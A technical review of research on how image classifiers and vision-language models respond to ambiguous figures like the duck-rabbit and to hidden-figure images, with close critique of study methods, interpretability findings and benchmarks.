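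Label counts could still matter during training. ImageNet has roughly the same number of photographs for most labels, so a classifier trained on it sees about 50 per cent more photographs of these rabbits than of these ducks. It also learns to separate ducks from geese, which have their own label. If it assigns a duck-like picture to "goose", the conversion doesn't count that probability towards "duck". More generally, the conversion hides how low both animals' probabilities may be. Even if a classifier's first answer is "teapot", an average rabbit probability of 0.004 and an average duck probability of 0.002 give a P(rabbit) of 67 per cent.

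Using a weighted coin to pick the classifier's answer is itself an assumption. Suppose a classifier gives the rabbit 60 per cent and the duck 40. The coin would produce six rabbits and four ducks in ten trials on average. When a classifier has to name one animal, the usual rule is to take the more probable one, which here would give "rabbit" on every trial. That rule would usually make the classifiers' curves steeper than the coin does, so part of any difference in sensitivity between people and classifiers comes from the researchers' choice of rule. We don't know which rule, if either, resembles what people do in half a second.

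### What an even split can mean

Another problem with the curve, whether it comes from people or classifiers, is that each point pools answers to ten different pictures. If half of the answers at some mixing ratio are "rabbit", every picture may have been hard to classify, or five seeds may have produced obvious ducks and the other five obvious rabbits. The PSE is the same in both cases, and a steep curve may show only that the generator changes animal at about the same ratio for every seed. Hu and colleagues distinguish bistable pictures, which have two clear readings, from indeterminate ones, which have no coherent reading. People forced to choose between two words could split evenly on either kind.

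Looking at the answers picture by picture helps to tell these cases apart. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, but reversed the test by starting from the classifiers' boundaries and asking whether people found the pictures there ambiguous. They used a diffusion model to generate handwritten digits that either left one classifier undecided between two numbers or made two classifiers disagree. After exclusions, 246 people had given 116,715 answers to nearly 20,000 of these digits, choosing freely from 0 to 9.

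People disagreed about more than half of the digits. For about 80 per cent of them, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended numbers, though not always in an even split. Wei and colleagues counted a digit as splitting opinion even if only one of its roughly six answers differed from the rest, so their success rate for balanced digits may include some that almost everyone read the same way.

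Wei and colleagues also compared which digits people and classifiers found hard. They measured the spread of answers by entropy, which is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the answers divide more evenly. For one classifier, VGG, the rank correlation between its entropy and people's was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after the researchers trained VGG further on people's answers. A classifier can therefore help researchers find pictures that divide people while giving almost no indication of which ones divide them most. The further training corrected much of this, so the mismatch was not a fixed limit of the network. Nobody has reported the same retraining for the duck-rabbit boundary, where it could show whether the lean towards rabbit is equally easy to remove.

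### Models that redraw both animals

A different kind of classifier can represent the two readings separately. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, turned text-to-image models into classifiers by making them reconstruct a test picture. They add noise to the picture, have the model remove it under each candidate prompt ("A bad photo of a duck", "A bad photo of a rabbit"), and choose the label whose reconstruction comes closest to the original:

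label = the y that minimises the average of w(t) × ‖x − x̂(x_t, y, t)‖²

Here x is the picture, x_t is the picture with noise of amount t added, and x̂ is the reconstruction under label y. The weight w(t) is larger for small amounts of noise, and the average is over many random draws of noise.

For visual illusions, Jaini and colleagues examined the models' reconstructions directly. Prompted with "an image of a duck", the models redrew the duck-rabbit as a duck facing left, and with "an image of a rabbit" they redrew it as a rabbit facing right. The researchers counted this as understanding the illusion because each animal appeared in the place and pose in which people see it. A reconstruction shows which part of the figure is treated as the ears or the bill, whereas a P(rabbit) of 0.5 on Hu and colleagues' curve does not show which end of the head a classifier treats as the front.

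The evidence is thin, though. Jaini and colleagues used only four pictures, some of them of objects in which people see a face, such as a rock, and judged the results by eye. The prompt also names the animal, so the model does not have to discover it. A useful control would be to ask for an animal that nobody sees in the drawing, such as Dinishak's skunk. If the model fitted a skunk into the same outline just as neatly, its duck and rabbit would be weaker evidence. Muse, one of the three models that passed the illusion test, performed only at about chance when Jaini and colleagues used it as a classifier, even on clean pictures. Evidently a model can redraw an animal on request without being able to pick its name from a list.

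Later work has cast doubt on one explanation for why these models resemble people. Jaini and colleagues found that their generative classifiers, unlike most others, go by shape when a picture combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. They thought training with noise was a crucial factor. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) points out that Imagen, the most human-like of the group, first shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. When Wolff, Klein and colleagues blurred the same pictures for a version of CLIP, without retraining it, its share of decisions by shape rose from 60 to 96 per cent, equal to the human average. Its errors also matched people's more closely than Imagen's did.

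Wolff and colleagues did not test duck-rabbits, so their result does not refute the reconstructions of both animals. But it suggests an easy experiment, which is to blur Hu and colleagues' pictures. If fur appears in the mixtures before a rabbit's outline does, classifiers that rely on texture would switch to "rabbit" early, and blurring should bring their boundary closer to people's.

Large objects and backgrounds strongly affect generative classifiers because the reconstruction error covers the whole picture. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with a CLIP model that uses the same text network. The diffusion classifier was less likely to give one object the colour or shape of its neighbour, but it lost far more accuracy when the background changed. It also did badly when the correct caption mentioned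 the largest object last. In a photograph, a pond might lower the error for "duck" whatever the animal looks like, but a drawing on a blank page avoids this problem.

Two of the 2023 researchers, Jaini and Geirhos, have since helped to test Google's video generator Veo 3 on illusions, though not on the duck-rabbit. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it the sniffing Dalmatian as the first frame of a video and judged that it understood the picture in all twelve attempts. The prompt was only an instruction to keep the camera still, so this time the researchers had not named the animal. However, a language model rewrites the prompt before the system generates a video, and it may have added the word "dog".

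## How vision-language models settle on one reading

Most vision-language models shown the duck-rabbit name only one animal, usually the duck, although they could answer "a duck and a rabbit". Researchers first showed this by comparing many models' answers. They have since begun to trace the answer through the network to find out whether evidence for the other animal is still present and at what stage the model settles on one reading.

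### Twelve early models and 29 pictures

Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images*, collected 29 ambiguous figures and made 121 versions of each by changing the brightness, tint, resolution or rotation. They tested twelve models from six families, one of which was CLIP and the rest early models that answer in text. To compare the two types, they gave each model a picture with two candidate labels and calculated a probability for each. For example, if "a vase" scores −4.5 and "two faces" scores −7.8, softmax gives the vase about 96 per cent.

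Most models clearly preferred one reading of each original picture, though LLaVA-1.5-13B and the Idefics models were more balanced. Because the models disagreed on which reading to prefer, the averages across all twelve were closer to an even split: 64 per cent for two faces in the Rubin vase, 62 for a Necker cube seen from above, 61 for the duck and 51 for the young woman in the young-old drawing. In free descriptions of the duck-rabbit, the models that answer in text all favoured the duck.

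The choice of language model seems to strongly affect which reading a vision-language model prefers. InstructBLIP and one version of BLIP-2 both use the language model Flan-T5, and their preferences across the pictures correlated at 0.96. Two other versions of BLIP-2 were trained on the same captioned pictures but use a different language model, and their preferences correlated with the Flan-T5 version's at only 0.52 and 0.41. Three CLIP networks had exactly the same preferences on the original pictures, although one was trained on a different and much larger collection. Panagopoulou and colleagues attribute this to the shared architecture, but separately trained networks almost never match this closely, so a software error is at least as likely.

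Changes in brightness, tint and resolution had little effect on most models. Rotation had a larger effect, especially on the duck-rabbit and the Rubin vase, and so did the wording of the labels. Swapping the labels for synonyms raised the average probability of the duck from 61 to 81 per cent. For a picture that shows either a grimacing face or a beggar, it raised the probability of the face from 26 to 94 per cent. The researchers suspect this happened because "panhandler", their synonym for "beggar", is a rare word. If so, the method partly measures how common a label is. Most models even had similar preferences when the strongest alterations left only a flat colour. Subtracting each label's score on a blank picture would remove some of the labels' influence.

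The models' preferences showed little agreement with people's. Three students said which reading they saw first, and they named the duck 89 per cent of the time but the cube seen from above only 11 per cent. Three people are too few to establish a human preference, but the researchers also had results from an earlier experiment in which 70 people saw eight versions of the Rubin vase. People favoured the faces in two versions and the vase in two others. The models favoured the faces in four versions, including the two in which people did, but did not share people's preference for the vase.

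### Rotation, red circles and verbal hints

Takatsuki and colleagues tested fewer kinds of picture but used better controls. They studied five models from the LLaVA family, all built on the same CLIP image network, and ran shorter checks on four models from other families. Each model had to list every animal in the image, in an answer starting with "I see a". They then measured the probability of each possible next word or part of a word, such as "bird" or "du" for the duck and "rabb" for the rabbit. They use "modulability" to mean how much visual or verbal cues shift the reported reading.

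None of the models identified the classic duck-rabbit drawing as an illusion when asked to describe it, but they could still have learned from captions to call it a duck. The researchers therefore generated 50 new duck-rabbits as visual anagrams, pictures that look like something else when rotated. A diffusion model makes a visual anagram by estimating the noise twice at each step, once with the picture upright and the prompt "drawing of a duck head", and once with the picture rotated and the prompt "drawing of a rabbit head". It then combines the two estimates, so each step moves the picture toward both prompts.

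The researchers chose the 50 pictures from 100 candidates. They showed each candidate to a separate model, GPT-5 nano, five times in each orientation, and kept it if at least four answers were a duck or similar bird in one orientation and at least four were a rabbit in the other. No people judged the pictures, so we know that a model can recognise the animals at the two end positions, but not whether people find the positions in between ambiguous.

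All the LLaVA models preferred the duck when the classic duck-rabbit drawing was upright, but a slight rotation made the rabbit more probable. Depending on the model, the answer switched at a measurable angle for 37 to 44 of the 50 new pictures. When the researchers rotated control pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, the preferred animal did not change. The switching resembles the gradual effect of orientation on people's answers, and memory of a famous drawing cannot explain it in the new pictures.

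The researchers also moved a small red circle across the classic duck-rabbit drawing and recorded each model's answer at each position. In the LLaVA models, a circle near the rabbit's mouth favoured the rabbit and one near the duck's bill favoured the duck, which roughly matches where people look when they report each animal. The match was less consistent in the other four models. CLIP's image network is known to respond to red circles drawn on pictures, so the five LLaVA models may agree because they are all built on that network.

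Verbal hints also shifted the answers. Hints that gave a first letter ("It starts with 'r'") had stronger and more consistent effects than hints that described the animal or the occasion ("It's terrestrial", "It's Easter"). To check whether the hints would produce the same answers regardless of the picture, the researchers tried them on control pictures that showed only the other animal. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, first-letter hints raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 23 and 43 per cent on ambiguous pictures, but only to between 3 and 5 per cent on the controls. When the picture showed only a rabbit, the hint "d" mostly made the model more likely to answer "deer", "dog" or "donkey".

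The picture therefore limits what a hint can do. But a hint about spelling narrows the choice of words, which is different from changing how someone sees a drawing. The Easter hint more closely resembles the seasonal effect in people, and it did favour the rabbit. However, "It's not Easter" did not reverse the effect. This suggests that the word "Easter" makes "rabbit" a more likely answer through association, whatever the rest of the sentence means.

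### One animal or two

A model might give the duck a higher probability than the rabbit and still name both in its answer. To measure how often models name only one animal, Takatsuki and colleagues used beam search, which extends several likely answers at once and keeps the most probable ones, in this case eight. They then added up the share of probability that went to answers naming one animal and the share that went to answers naming several.

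LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned about 10 per cent of its probability to answers naming several animals when shown the new duck-rabbits, even near the angle where duck and rabbit were equally likely. It assigned such answers at least 98 per cent when shown control images of two animals side by side. The model can evidently name two animals, so its single answer to the duck-rabbit is not just a habit of naming one thing.

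One possible explanation is that the models treat the duck-rabbit as one object with two possible names. When the researchers asked how many objects were in the image, all five LLaVA models answered "1" for the ambiguous pictures and "2" for the side-by-side controls, with probabilities of at least 87 per cent.

The next test used a figure-ground picture, a black-and-white circle resembling a yin-yang symbol that shows a raven or a bear. Three of the models often named both animals, and these three were also the least confident that there was only one object.

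| LLaVA model | Duck-rabbits: answers "1 object" | Duck-rabbits: names several animals | Raven-bear: answers "1 object" | Raven-bear: names several animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-7B | 88% | 12% | 18% | 51% |
| 1.5-13B | 89% | 3% | 35% | 43% |
| 1.6-Vicuna-7B | 99% | 0% | 60% | 45% |
| 1.6-Mistral-7B | 96% | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| Llama3-Next-8B | 96% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

In the raven-bear picture, the two animals occupy different parts of the circle, so naming both is a reasonable answer. The result therefore shows a limit on where the duck-rabbit finding applies more than a failure of the three models. It also comes from only one picture and five related models, so the link between counting and naming could be partly a coincidence.

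Some models' preference for a single reading is also easy to weaken. After the researchers added the sentence "There are two animals", the two LLaVA-1.5 models gave 37 to 56 per cent of the probability to answers naming more than one animal. Three of the models from other families barely changed.

### Competing evidence in the image patches

Takatsuki and colleagues examined what happens inside LLaVA-1.5-7B between the picture and the answer. The language model receives a list of numbers for each of the picture's 576 patches, and each layer changes those numbers.

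The researchers first used the logit lens. At its last layer, a language model multiplies its internal numbers by a fixed matrix to score every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this matrix to the numbers from an earlier layer, here those for a single image patch, to show which words would score highest if processing stopped there. They counted a patch as a bird patch or a rabbit patch if the corresponding word reached a probability of 10 per cent at any layer.

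The classic duck-rabbit drawing contained both kinds of patch, in partly different places. These patches overlapped with the regions from which the model's attention heads, which carry information between positions, drew evidence for each animal. Although the same lines belong to both animals, the model evidently relies more on some parts of the drawn head for the duck and more on others for the rabbit.

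The logit lens shows only that a word can be read from a patch, and the model might not use that information. The researchers therefore tried ablation, removing part of a network's internal activity to see what changes. When they set the activity for the bird patches or the rabbit patches to zero, the probability of that animal's word fell almost to zero. Removing the same number of randomly chosen patches would help show how specific this effect is.

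Rotation and the red circle seem to change the model's reading by shifting the balance between bird patches and rabbit patches. When the researchers rotated the drawing by a few degrees or moved the circle, the gap between the numbers of bird and rabbit patches broadly tracked the gap between the two words' final scores. Both scores rose sharply from about layer 20 and stayed in competition until the final layer.

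Most of the effect of a verbal hint, such as "It starts with 'r'", travelled through the text, from the hint to the position where the language model produces its answer, mainly in layers 15 to 20. The researchers had expected the hint to make the model collect more information from the rabbit patches. They tested this with patching, which copies part of the internal activity from one run of a model into another. If the copied part carries the hint's effect, the answer should change. They ran the model with a useful hint and with a useless one ("It starts with 'x'"), and copied only the numbers that determine which patches the words attend to. This accounted for about 3 per cent of the hint's effect.

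A hint to LLaVA-1.5-7B changes the word it produces but hardly changes the parts of the picture that its answer depends on. People seem to respond differently. When Wolf and colleagues asked people to see a particular animal in the duck-rabbit, their gaze moved to a different part of the drawing. A person and a model can therefore change their answers in the same way through quite different processes.

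Patching also gave some support to the counting idea. The researchers copied single patches from a side-by-side control into the ambiguous picture. A few of these patches made the model more likely both to answer "2" when asked for a count and to continue "I see a bird" with "and". The logit lens could not read "bird" or "rabbit" from most of them. Counting and naming a second animal thus appear to share some internal machinery, but what they share need not be a count, since a patch that signals a second animal nearby would have both effects. In Llama3-LLaVA-Next-8B, some patches changed the continuation while barely affecting the count, so the number of objects cannot be the whole explanation.

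### Features for both readings in the image network

Agate (2026), in *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning*, examined the output of the image network before it reaches the language model. The model was LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B, one of the five that Takatsuki and colleagues tested. The 83 pictures were the 29 from Panagopoulou and colleagues, 53 from a newer collection called AmbiBench, and a computer-drawn Necker cube.

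Agate first collected 40 captions per picture using neutral requests such as "Describe this image", with another language model judging which reading each caption expressed. The responses fell into three regimes:

- **Default-dominant (38 pictures):** the captions clearly favoured one reading without any prompting. The duck-rabbits leaned towards the duck in this way.
- **Force-dominant (7 pictures):** at least 95 per cent of captions expressed neither reading, but when asked to choose between the two, the model picked one of them at least 70 per cent of the time.
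- **Force-balanced (3 pictures):** neutral captions again expressed neither reading, and the forced choices split almost evenly. All three were Necker cubes.

The other 35 pictures fell in between. A model may have one or both readings even if its caption expresses neither. For example, a person who can say which face of a cube is in front could still reasonably describe the picture as "a wireframe drawing of a cube."

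To look for the two readings inside the image network, Agate trained a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of internal numbers x as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ f_i d_i

Each d_i is a dictionary pattern, called a feature, and f_i is how active it is. Agate's dictionary had 65,536 features, of which at most 32 could be active for any patch. This limit encourages each feature to represent something recognisable, such as a bill or fur, whereas a single number in the original list usually contributes to many unrelated things. The reconstructions captured 93 per cent of the variation in the original numbers.

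For each type of picture, Agate chose the 15 features per reading that best separated unambiguous examples, such as pictures of ducks and rabbits. Features for both readings were active in 50 of the 69 testable ambiguous figures. Those 50 included all 12 duck-rabbits, 13 of 14 Necker cubes and 7 of 8 young-old drawings, but only 7 of 16 face-vase pictures.

The count depends on what "active" means. Agate counted the rabbit features as active if they exceeded their median activity on pictures of ducks. By that definition, up to half of ordinary duck pictures would also have active rabbit features. 12 out of 12 is well above this level, but 7 out of 16 is not, and the overall figure of 72 per cent is less striking than it first seems.

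Agate acknowledges that two baselines are missing. One would repeat the test with randomly chosen features, to see how often two arbitrary sets are active together. The other would shuffle the labels on the unambiguous pictures before choosing the features, to see how much of the result the selection procedure can produce on its own. Agate also tested only one model and one trained autoencoder. Testing plain line drawings of ducks would also be useful, because many of the unambiguous examples were realistic generated scenes and the difference in style could affect the features.

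### Steering the captions

Agate next tested whether these features could change what the model wrote. The method, called steering, adds a multiple α of the average feature pattern for one reading to the image network's output:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the average of the 15 dictionary patterns for the chosen reading. Agate tried six strengths from 0.5 to 16 and produced one caption per picture at each strength. A fluency check ruled out settings that made the captions much less natural.

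Without steering, 11 of the 12 duck-rabbit captions named the duck. With steering towards the rabbit, 2 of the 12 captions named the rabbit at the lowest strength and 4 did at the highest, which was 32 times stronger. With only one caption per picture, chance could account for much of that difference.

For pictures with a hidden face, steering towards the face increased its share of captions from 30 to 60 per cent, but steering towards the rest of the scene never raised the scene's share above the original 50 per cent. For the seven young-old drawings, no steering strength in either direction produced a caption that named a young or an old woman, although the captions included more about hair, a hat or a dramatic eyelash.

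Agate takes the young-old result as evidence that the language model, not the image network, prevents a choice. A simpler possible explanation is that "a drawing of a woman" is true under both readings, so a caption need not mention her age, while a caption that names the animal in a duck-rabbit has to choose. Repeating the steering on the same drawings while asking "Is this a young woman or an old woman?" would separate the two explanations. The model does choose when asked that question, so Agate's interpretation would be much stronger if steering still had no effect on its choice.

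Agate's description of these drawings is also inconsistent. The caption analysis places most of them in the force-dominant group, because the model clearly favors one reading when forced to choose, but the steering section calls them force-balanced. These drawings therefore cannot show how steering affects pictures on which forced choices split evenly. Agate did not test steering on the Necker cubes, which would have been the right pictures for this.

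### Where the choice is made

Both studies find that evidence for both readings gets through the image network. Agate finds features for both in the image network's output, and Takatsuki and colleagues find patches for both inside the language model, where the words for the two readings compete until the last layer. The studies differ on how much the image network has already determined which reading the model settles on.

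Agate argues that the choice happens after the image network, because features for both readings are active whether the captions favour one reading or neither. But a yes-or-no measure of activity misses the relative strength of the two readings, and a picture could activate both sets of features but the duck features far more. Takatsuki and colleagues measured this balance by counting patches, and it broadly predicted the answer as the picture changed. The image network may therefore represent one animal more strongly, and the language model may usually report that animal, though a verbal hint can change the answer. Checking whether the ratio between the two sets of features predicts the captions in Agate's data would test this directly.

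Comparisons of related models provide some of the evidence that the language model contributes to the choice of reading. The Vicuna and Mistral versions of LLaVA-1.6 start from the same CLIP network, but on the raven-bear picture the Vicuna version gave 45 per cent of the probability to naming both animals and the Mistral version gave none. Their different language models are a likely cause, but training also adjusted the image network and the connecting layer separately in each version, so the difference could have arisen there instead. The contrast between versions of BLIP-2 also suggests that the language model matters.

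All of this evidence about model internals comes from small models in one family, released in 2023 and 2024. Larger and newer models may settle on a reading at a different stage, especially if they process a picture several times before answering.

### Whether models recognise that a picture is ambiguous

A model that names one animal might still detect that the picture is ambiguous, but the most direct evidence on ambiguous figures is discouraging. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1 and models from the Gemini and Qwen families, on pictures that depend on various grouping effects. On its three sets of multistable pictures, no model came close to the average score of seven people.

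In 2026, Ma, Jiang and colleagues released AmbiBench, a much larger set of 2,238 ambiguous images. According to Agate, they found attention heads associated with switching between readings. Amplifying these heads raised the accuracy of a small model, InternVL3-2B, from 29 to 42 per cent. This suggests that the model had information about the other reading that it did not normally use, though most of its answers were still wrong.

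Another approach is to look for uncertainty in repeated answers, and semantic entropy is a standard measure of it. A researcher asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words, then groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If every answer is "duck", the model appears certain.

Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, found that this measure can miss uncertainty that comes from the picture. In one of their examples, a model kept answering "pouch" for an object that was really a bag. After they added slight random noise to the picture, the answers spread across "pouch", "bag" and "pocket". Their own measure therefore asks the question about ten slightly noisy copies of the picture, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates

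U = Σ w_k w_l d(k, l), summed over all pairs of different groups.

Here w_k is the share of answers in group k, and d(k, l) is the distance in meaning between typical answers from groups k and l. If six answers are "pouch", four are "bag" and the distance between them is 0.5, then U = 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.24. If all ten answers mean the same thing, U is zero, even if their wording differs.

Huy and colleagues scored each measure by how often it gave a wrong answer a higher uncertainty than a right one, so 0.5 is chance. On a set of questions whose wording suggests an answer the picture contradicts, ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.535 for Qwen2.5-VL and the new measure scored 0.650. For Gemma 3 the improvement was negligible, from 0.660 to 0.665. Asking the models how confident they were was about as good as chance, scoring 0.52 and 0.50.

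These pictures are misleading, but each has a correct answer, so the scores show how well uncertainty predicts mistakes. Both readings of a duck-rabbit are correct, so a model should be uncertain. It would be easy to apply the method to the visual anagrams and check whether U peaks near the angle where the answer switches. If it did, the model's answers taken together would at least reflect the ambiguity, even if no single answer mentioned it.

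Huy and colleagues also found that rewording a question usually changed the answers more than adding noise to the picture did. This fits the strong effect of labels in the 2024 study. It also means that when researchers test ambiguity by asking in several different ways, the spread of answers may reflect the questions more than the picture.

*Seeing Isn't Resolving* (2026) studied ambiguous requests rather than ambiguous figures. It tested whether models notice that an instruction about a picture could refer to more than one thing. Models did much better when the ambiguity came from the words than when it came from the picture, for instance because several objects of the same kind were present. One model labelled every example ambiguous, so it caught all the ambiguous cases but couldn't tell them from the clear ones. A test that uses duck-rabbits therefore also needs ordinary pictures of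 ducks, to detect models that call every picture ambiguous.

*AmbiSteer* (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict, from Qwen3-VL's internal activity, whether a question about a picture was ambiguous. The classifier was right 77 per cent of the time on one set of new questions and 94 per cent on another. A model's internal activity can therefore contain information about ambiguity even if its answer doesn't mention it. Nobody has shown the same for the duck-rabbit, where the question is clear and only the picture is ambiguous.

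### What a single answer leaves out

People who keep looking at the duck-rabbit usually see it switch between duck and rabbit. A standard vision-language model encodes the picture once and then writes an answer, so its reading can't change with continued viewing. Panagopoulou and colleagues used small changes in brightness, tint and resolution as a substitute for viewing time. The models' preferences stayed mostly the same, but a series of slightly different pictures is a poor substitute for looking at one picture for half a minute.

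Asking the model repeatedly does not solve the problem. If a model answers "duck" with probability p each time, in separate conversations, two successive answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.6 this is 48 per cent, whether the questions are a second or a day apart. But what a person saw a moment ago affects what they see next. If the question is repeated within one conversation, the earlier answer is part of the text the model responds to. A model that changes its answer after "look again" may be treating the request as a sign that it was wrong.

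Takatsuki and colleagues suggest several experiments that would come closer to how people view ambiguous images. One is to show a model the same rotated pictures in clockwise and then anticlockwise order. If the answer switches at a different angle in each direction, the model's earlier readings are influencing its later ones. Another uses models such as DeepEyes, which can zoom in on parts of a picture while answering. Researchers could record which part of the duck-rabbit the model selects and check whether it switches regions before it switches animals, as they have done with people's eye movements.

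## Figures hidden in scenes and visible only at a coarse scale

In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same lines form both animals. Image generators can also make pictures that show different things at different scales. Such a picture might show a street market up close and a cat or a word from across the room. People who miss the hidden figure can often find it by squinting, stepping back or shrinking the picture on a screen.

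Vision-language models usually miss the hidden figure too, and there are two main explanations. A model may lack the concept, so it can't recognise a cat from its overall shape. Or it may have the concept, but information about the figure never reaches the part of the model that holds the concept.

### Coarse and fine structure in one picture

Spatial frequency measures how often an image alternates between light and dark over a given distance. It is high for leaves and brickwork, which alternate every few pixels, and low for a large pale cat on a darker background, which alternates once over hundreds of pixels. Any picture is a sum of patterns at many frequencies, so the low frequencies can show one thing and the high frequencies another. Oliva, Torralba and Schyns used this in 2006 to make "hybrid images", which look different from near and far.

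Li, Cai and Wang (2025), in *SemVink*, hid figures with Stable Diffusion 1.5, the generator Hu and colleagues used for their duck-rabbits. They added a network called ControlNet, which makes the generator follow the layout of a guide image as well as a text prompt. The guide is a black-and-white picture of the word or figure to hide, and the prompt describes an unrelated scene. The generator fills in details that suit the scene but are lighter where the guide is white and darker where it is black. For example, it might put sunlit awnings inside the outline of a cat and shaded doorways outside it. Li and colleagues set the guide's strength between 1.2 and 1.4 because people could not see the figure at lower values and the scene looked unnatural at higher ones.

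Suppose one of these pictures is 1,024 pixels wide, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Inside the cat, brightness alternates between 100 and 220 every two pixels, averaging 160. Outside it, brightness alternates between 60 and 180, averaging 120. Neighbouring details differ by 120 everywhere, but the cat is on average only 40 brighter than its background.

A program shrinks the picture to an eighth of its width and height by replacing each block of 8 by 8 pixels with one pixel of roughly the block's average brightness. The light and dark details within each block cancel out, which leaves a plain cat with a brightness of 160 on a background of 120. A cat that was 400 pixels tall is now 50 pixels tall, which is still large enough to recognise.

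A blur has a similar effect without changing the size of the picture. It is a low-pass filter, which means that it keeps low frequencies and removes high ones. A Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives the nearest ones the most weight. If the blur has width σ, it multiplies the strength of a pattern with frequency f by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

With σ = 4 pixels, details that repeat every four pixels (f = 1/4) vanish almost completely, while a pattern that repeats every 500 pixels keeps 99.9 per cent of its strength.

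Squinting blurs the image in the eye, and stepping back makes the details too small to see. Raising the contrast doesn't suppress the details, because it strengthens them by the same factor as the figure. Doubling the contrast in the example would turn differences of 120 and 40 into 240 and 80.

### HC-Bench before and after shrinking

Li and colleagues used these pictures to build HC-Bench, a test with 56 hidden words and 56 hidden objects, such as faces, animals and vehicles. Half of the words are in Latin script and the rest in Chinese and other scripts. The researchers asked eleven models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, what each picture contained and whether anything was hidden in it. Eight models found nothing in any picture. Grok 3 had the best score, 5.4 per cent on the objects. When a follow-up question named the hidden word or object, the highest score was still only 10.7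 per cent.

The researchers then shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels. Every model now scored at least 91 per cent on both words and objects, and o4-mini scored 100 per cent on both. Since the models had not changed, this looks like strong evidence that they already had the concepts and that fine detail had kept them from identifying the hidden figures.

A later test found a much smaller improvement. In *When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the 56 hidden words to five newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models again did badly on the original pictures, scoring 2 to 5 per cent. They read only 13 to 34 per cent of the words when the pictures were shrunk to an eighth, and 9 to 25 per cent at 40 by 40 pixels.

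The difference may come from the procedure. Li and colleagues' instructions allowed a follow-up question that named the answer if a model failed the direct question, and their results for the shrunken pictures combine answers to both questions. A model that tends to agree would score well on the follow-up. Asking about words that were not in the picture would have exposed this tendency, but the researchers did not report doing so. Li and colleagues may also have chosen a suitable size for each picture, whereas Peng and colleagues used the same two reductions throughout.

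How well people do on HC-Bench is also unclear. Li and colleagues describe finding the hidden content as instinctive for people but report no human scores. Peng and colleagues asked two readers to try, with squinting allowed, and the readers found the hidden word in 35.7 per cent of the pictures on average. Two readers are too few for a reliable score, but the result suggests that some of the pictures are hard for everyone.

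Li and colleagues also tried to imitate squinting by lowering the brightness and raising the contrast of one picture. This did not help any of the five models they tested, as we would expect from the example of the cat. But they did not blur the picture, so squinting might still help.

One proposed explanation for the models' failure is that they represent full-sized pictures redundantly. A full-sized picture produced about 1,000 nearly identical lists of numbers for its patches, while a shrunken one produced about 10. But many models divide a smaller picture into fewer patches, so the number of repeats would fall even if repetition didn't contribute to the failure.

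### Hidden animals and low-pass filters

IllusionAnimals is closer to the duck-rabbit because every hidden figure is an animal. It is one of the Illusory VQA tests that Rostamkhani and colleagues published in 2025. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) describes how a language model writes a prompt for a natural-looking scene, a generator embeds an animal in the scene, and the model under test has to say which of ten animals is there. Rostamkhani and colleagues also applied a low-pass filter to the pictures to see whether models would then find the figure.

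Filtering helps newer models. Peng and colleagues tested the same five models on pictures from Illusory VQA, but did not say which of its sets they used. They measured word error rate, the number of words a reader would have to add, remove or change to correct an answer, divided by the number of words in the correct answer. The rate fell from between 120 and 190 per cent on the original pictures to between 65 and 91 per cent on the filtered ones.

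This error rate suits long texts better than the names of animals. If the correct answer is "cat" and a model answers "a busy market", the error rate is 300 per cent, so some of the improvement could come from shorter answers. But if every correct answer was a single word, a rate of 65 per cent means that at least 35 per cent of the answers were exactly right.

Chen and Soydaner trained a CLIP network to compare several processed versions of each picture, including a low-pass filtered one, with reference pictures of the possible hidden figures. Their system matched or exceeded human performance on IllusionAnimals. But there are only ten possible answers, so the system only has to pick the best match among ten reference pictures, which requires much less than a general concept of a cat.

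### Broader tests of illusions and hidden structure

Multiple-choice questions give models more help, and the best models do fairly well on them. *Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, February 2026) introduced VIA-Bench, a set of 1,004 questions about illusions and anomalies. About 117 of them cover illusions based on Gestalt grouping, the category closest to hidden figures. Gemini 3 Pro answered 79 per cent of these correctly when a program extracted the chosen option, and 84 per cent when a language model judged the answers. People answered 97 per cent correctly, and random guessing would give 23 per cent.

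Most other models scored far lower. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27 per cent, less than the 35 per cent that GPT-4 Turbo scored without the pictures. The questions evidently give away some of the answers. Each question also offers "Not Sure", which is never correct, so a model that chooses it when uncertain can score below chance. Asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to reason step by step barely changed its score, from 66 to 65 per cent, possibly because reasoning can't help much if the model hasn't picked up the figure from the image.

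*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark published in November, has 54 vision tasks, seven of them in a category called "hidden structure" (HID). These seven include working out where the walls of a room run behind the furniture and how far an object extends behind another. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score in the category, 48.7 out of 100. That score is little evidence of how well a model finds hidden figures, because a model could draw the hidden part of a wall well and still miss a cat made of awnings. MarrBench also has a camouflage task, but it is one of seven in the grouping category, and only the category score is given here, with Gemini 4 Argon leading at 80.5.

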